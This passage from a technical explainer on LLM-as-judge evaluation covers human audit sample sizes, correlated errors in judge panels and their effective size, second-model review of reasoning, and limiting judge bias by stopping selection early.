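audited questions. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the significance level with the 80% chance. If the judge's verdicts on F and G differ on 18% of questions, allowing for the noise in its 20,000 comparisons raises the number to about 1,160.

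| Method | Questions that people must check |
|---|---|
| Judge scores 20,000 questions, people audit both answers to a random sample | 1,160 |
| No judge, people mark both prompts' answers to the same questions | 1,740 |
| No judge, people mark each prompt on different questions | 2,900 for each prompt |

The second row assumes people give the two prompts different marks on 20% of questions, and the third assumes the prompts' true accuracies are 80% and 77%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing candidates question by question, as in the second row, and calculating the sample size before starting. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining these paired comparisons with averages over repeated answers can considerably reduce the smallest detectable difference.

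The judge saves a third of the human work in this example, but only because it scored so many questions. With 2,000 judge-scored questions instead of 20,000, the simple formula would require about 5,000 audits, so ignoring the judge would be better. The size of the gap matters even more. Detecting a 6-point gap takes about 270 audits, or 540 human marks, since each audit covers two answers. Confirming a 3-point lead takes over 2,300 marks, and many developers will reasonably decide that the choice between F and G isn't worth that much work.

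### Panels of judges

Collecting more verdicts from one judge often can't replace even a small number of human votes. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 23 pairs of AI systems in which human voters clearly preferred one system. For each pair, 100 human votes or fewer were enough to establish which system was better. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash-Lite each matched the human result on 22 of the pairs with 25 verdicts per pair. But three other judges failed to match it reliably on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, at any sample size tested. One of the three was Claude Opus, so choosing the most capable model doesn't ensure agreement with people.

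Averaging the scores of several judges reduces noise and some biases. A bias that only one judge has is divided by the number of judges. If one of five judges gives models from its own family a 15-point advantage and the others don't, the advantage in the average score is 3 points. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share.

How much a panel helps depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the average error is the same as for

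effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This can't exceed 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited panel is worth only 2.5 independent judges.

| Source | Panel | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| SynthAVE | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
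| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine models' judgments of how pairs of sentences were logically related with the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 90.9% of the time. The full panel scored 72.0%, no better than its best member, and did worse than the best member on two other datasets. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

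*SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of judges to check product labels and found that the panel beat each of its members. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding another prompt for the same model. Even if one judge is better than the panel, a developer needs trusted labels to find out which one.

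Better judges may share more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the three leading models in the table's last row were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The effective number of judges measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, not how often its majority is right. Combining six leading models with five small ones raised this number from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was the most accurate on a set of safety questions, but the three leading models did slightly better on general ones (93.3% against 91.5%).

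Counting every judge's vote as separate evidence also makes results look too certain. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons on sets of 100 questions, one candidate's lead was statistically significant when they counted all the votes separately but not when they counted each question once. A developer should therefore average the panel's votes on each question before calculating a margin of error.

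A second judge can also review the first one's reasoning instead of voting. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) planted misleading cues in questions, such as a claim that experts preferred a wrong answer. Review by another model raised accuracy from 80.5% to 88.4% when the researchers knew the type of cue and chose the reviewer to match. A model's own resistance to a cue didn't predict how well it reviewed. On questions with claims about majority opinion, Kimi-K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time when it answered alone, but only 40% of the time when it reviewed another model's reasoning. The experiment didn't test biases towards length or formatting, and a reviewer that shares such a bias may not correct it.

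### Stopping the selection early

Choosing from fewer candidates, or running fewer rounds, limits the effect of both noise and bias without removing either. The winner's average bias grows with the expected maximum score, so picking from 16 candidates instead of 100 reduces that bias by about 30%. In the simple model with normally distributed quality and bias, the winner's gain in quality falls by the same share, so stopping early makes the winning score less inflated but selects a worse model on average. Softened best-of-n involves a similar tradeoff.

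Stopping early is more useful when selection is repeated. In the previous section's five-round example, stopping after round 3 would have kept nearly all of the gain in quality and less than half of the bias, but the judge's scores did not indicate when to stop.

Human audits can measure real improvement only roughly. Rounds 4 and 5 together raised quality by half a point. With the same variance as in the audit of F and G, detecting a gain that small would take nearly 40,000 audited questions, even if the judge scored unlimited questions. A developer can more easily check whether the judge's bias has grown. In those two rounds, the score rose by 3.8 points and the bias by 3.3, so auditing about 900 questions to compare the winners of rounds 3 and 5 would probably show that most of the apparent improvement wasn't real.
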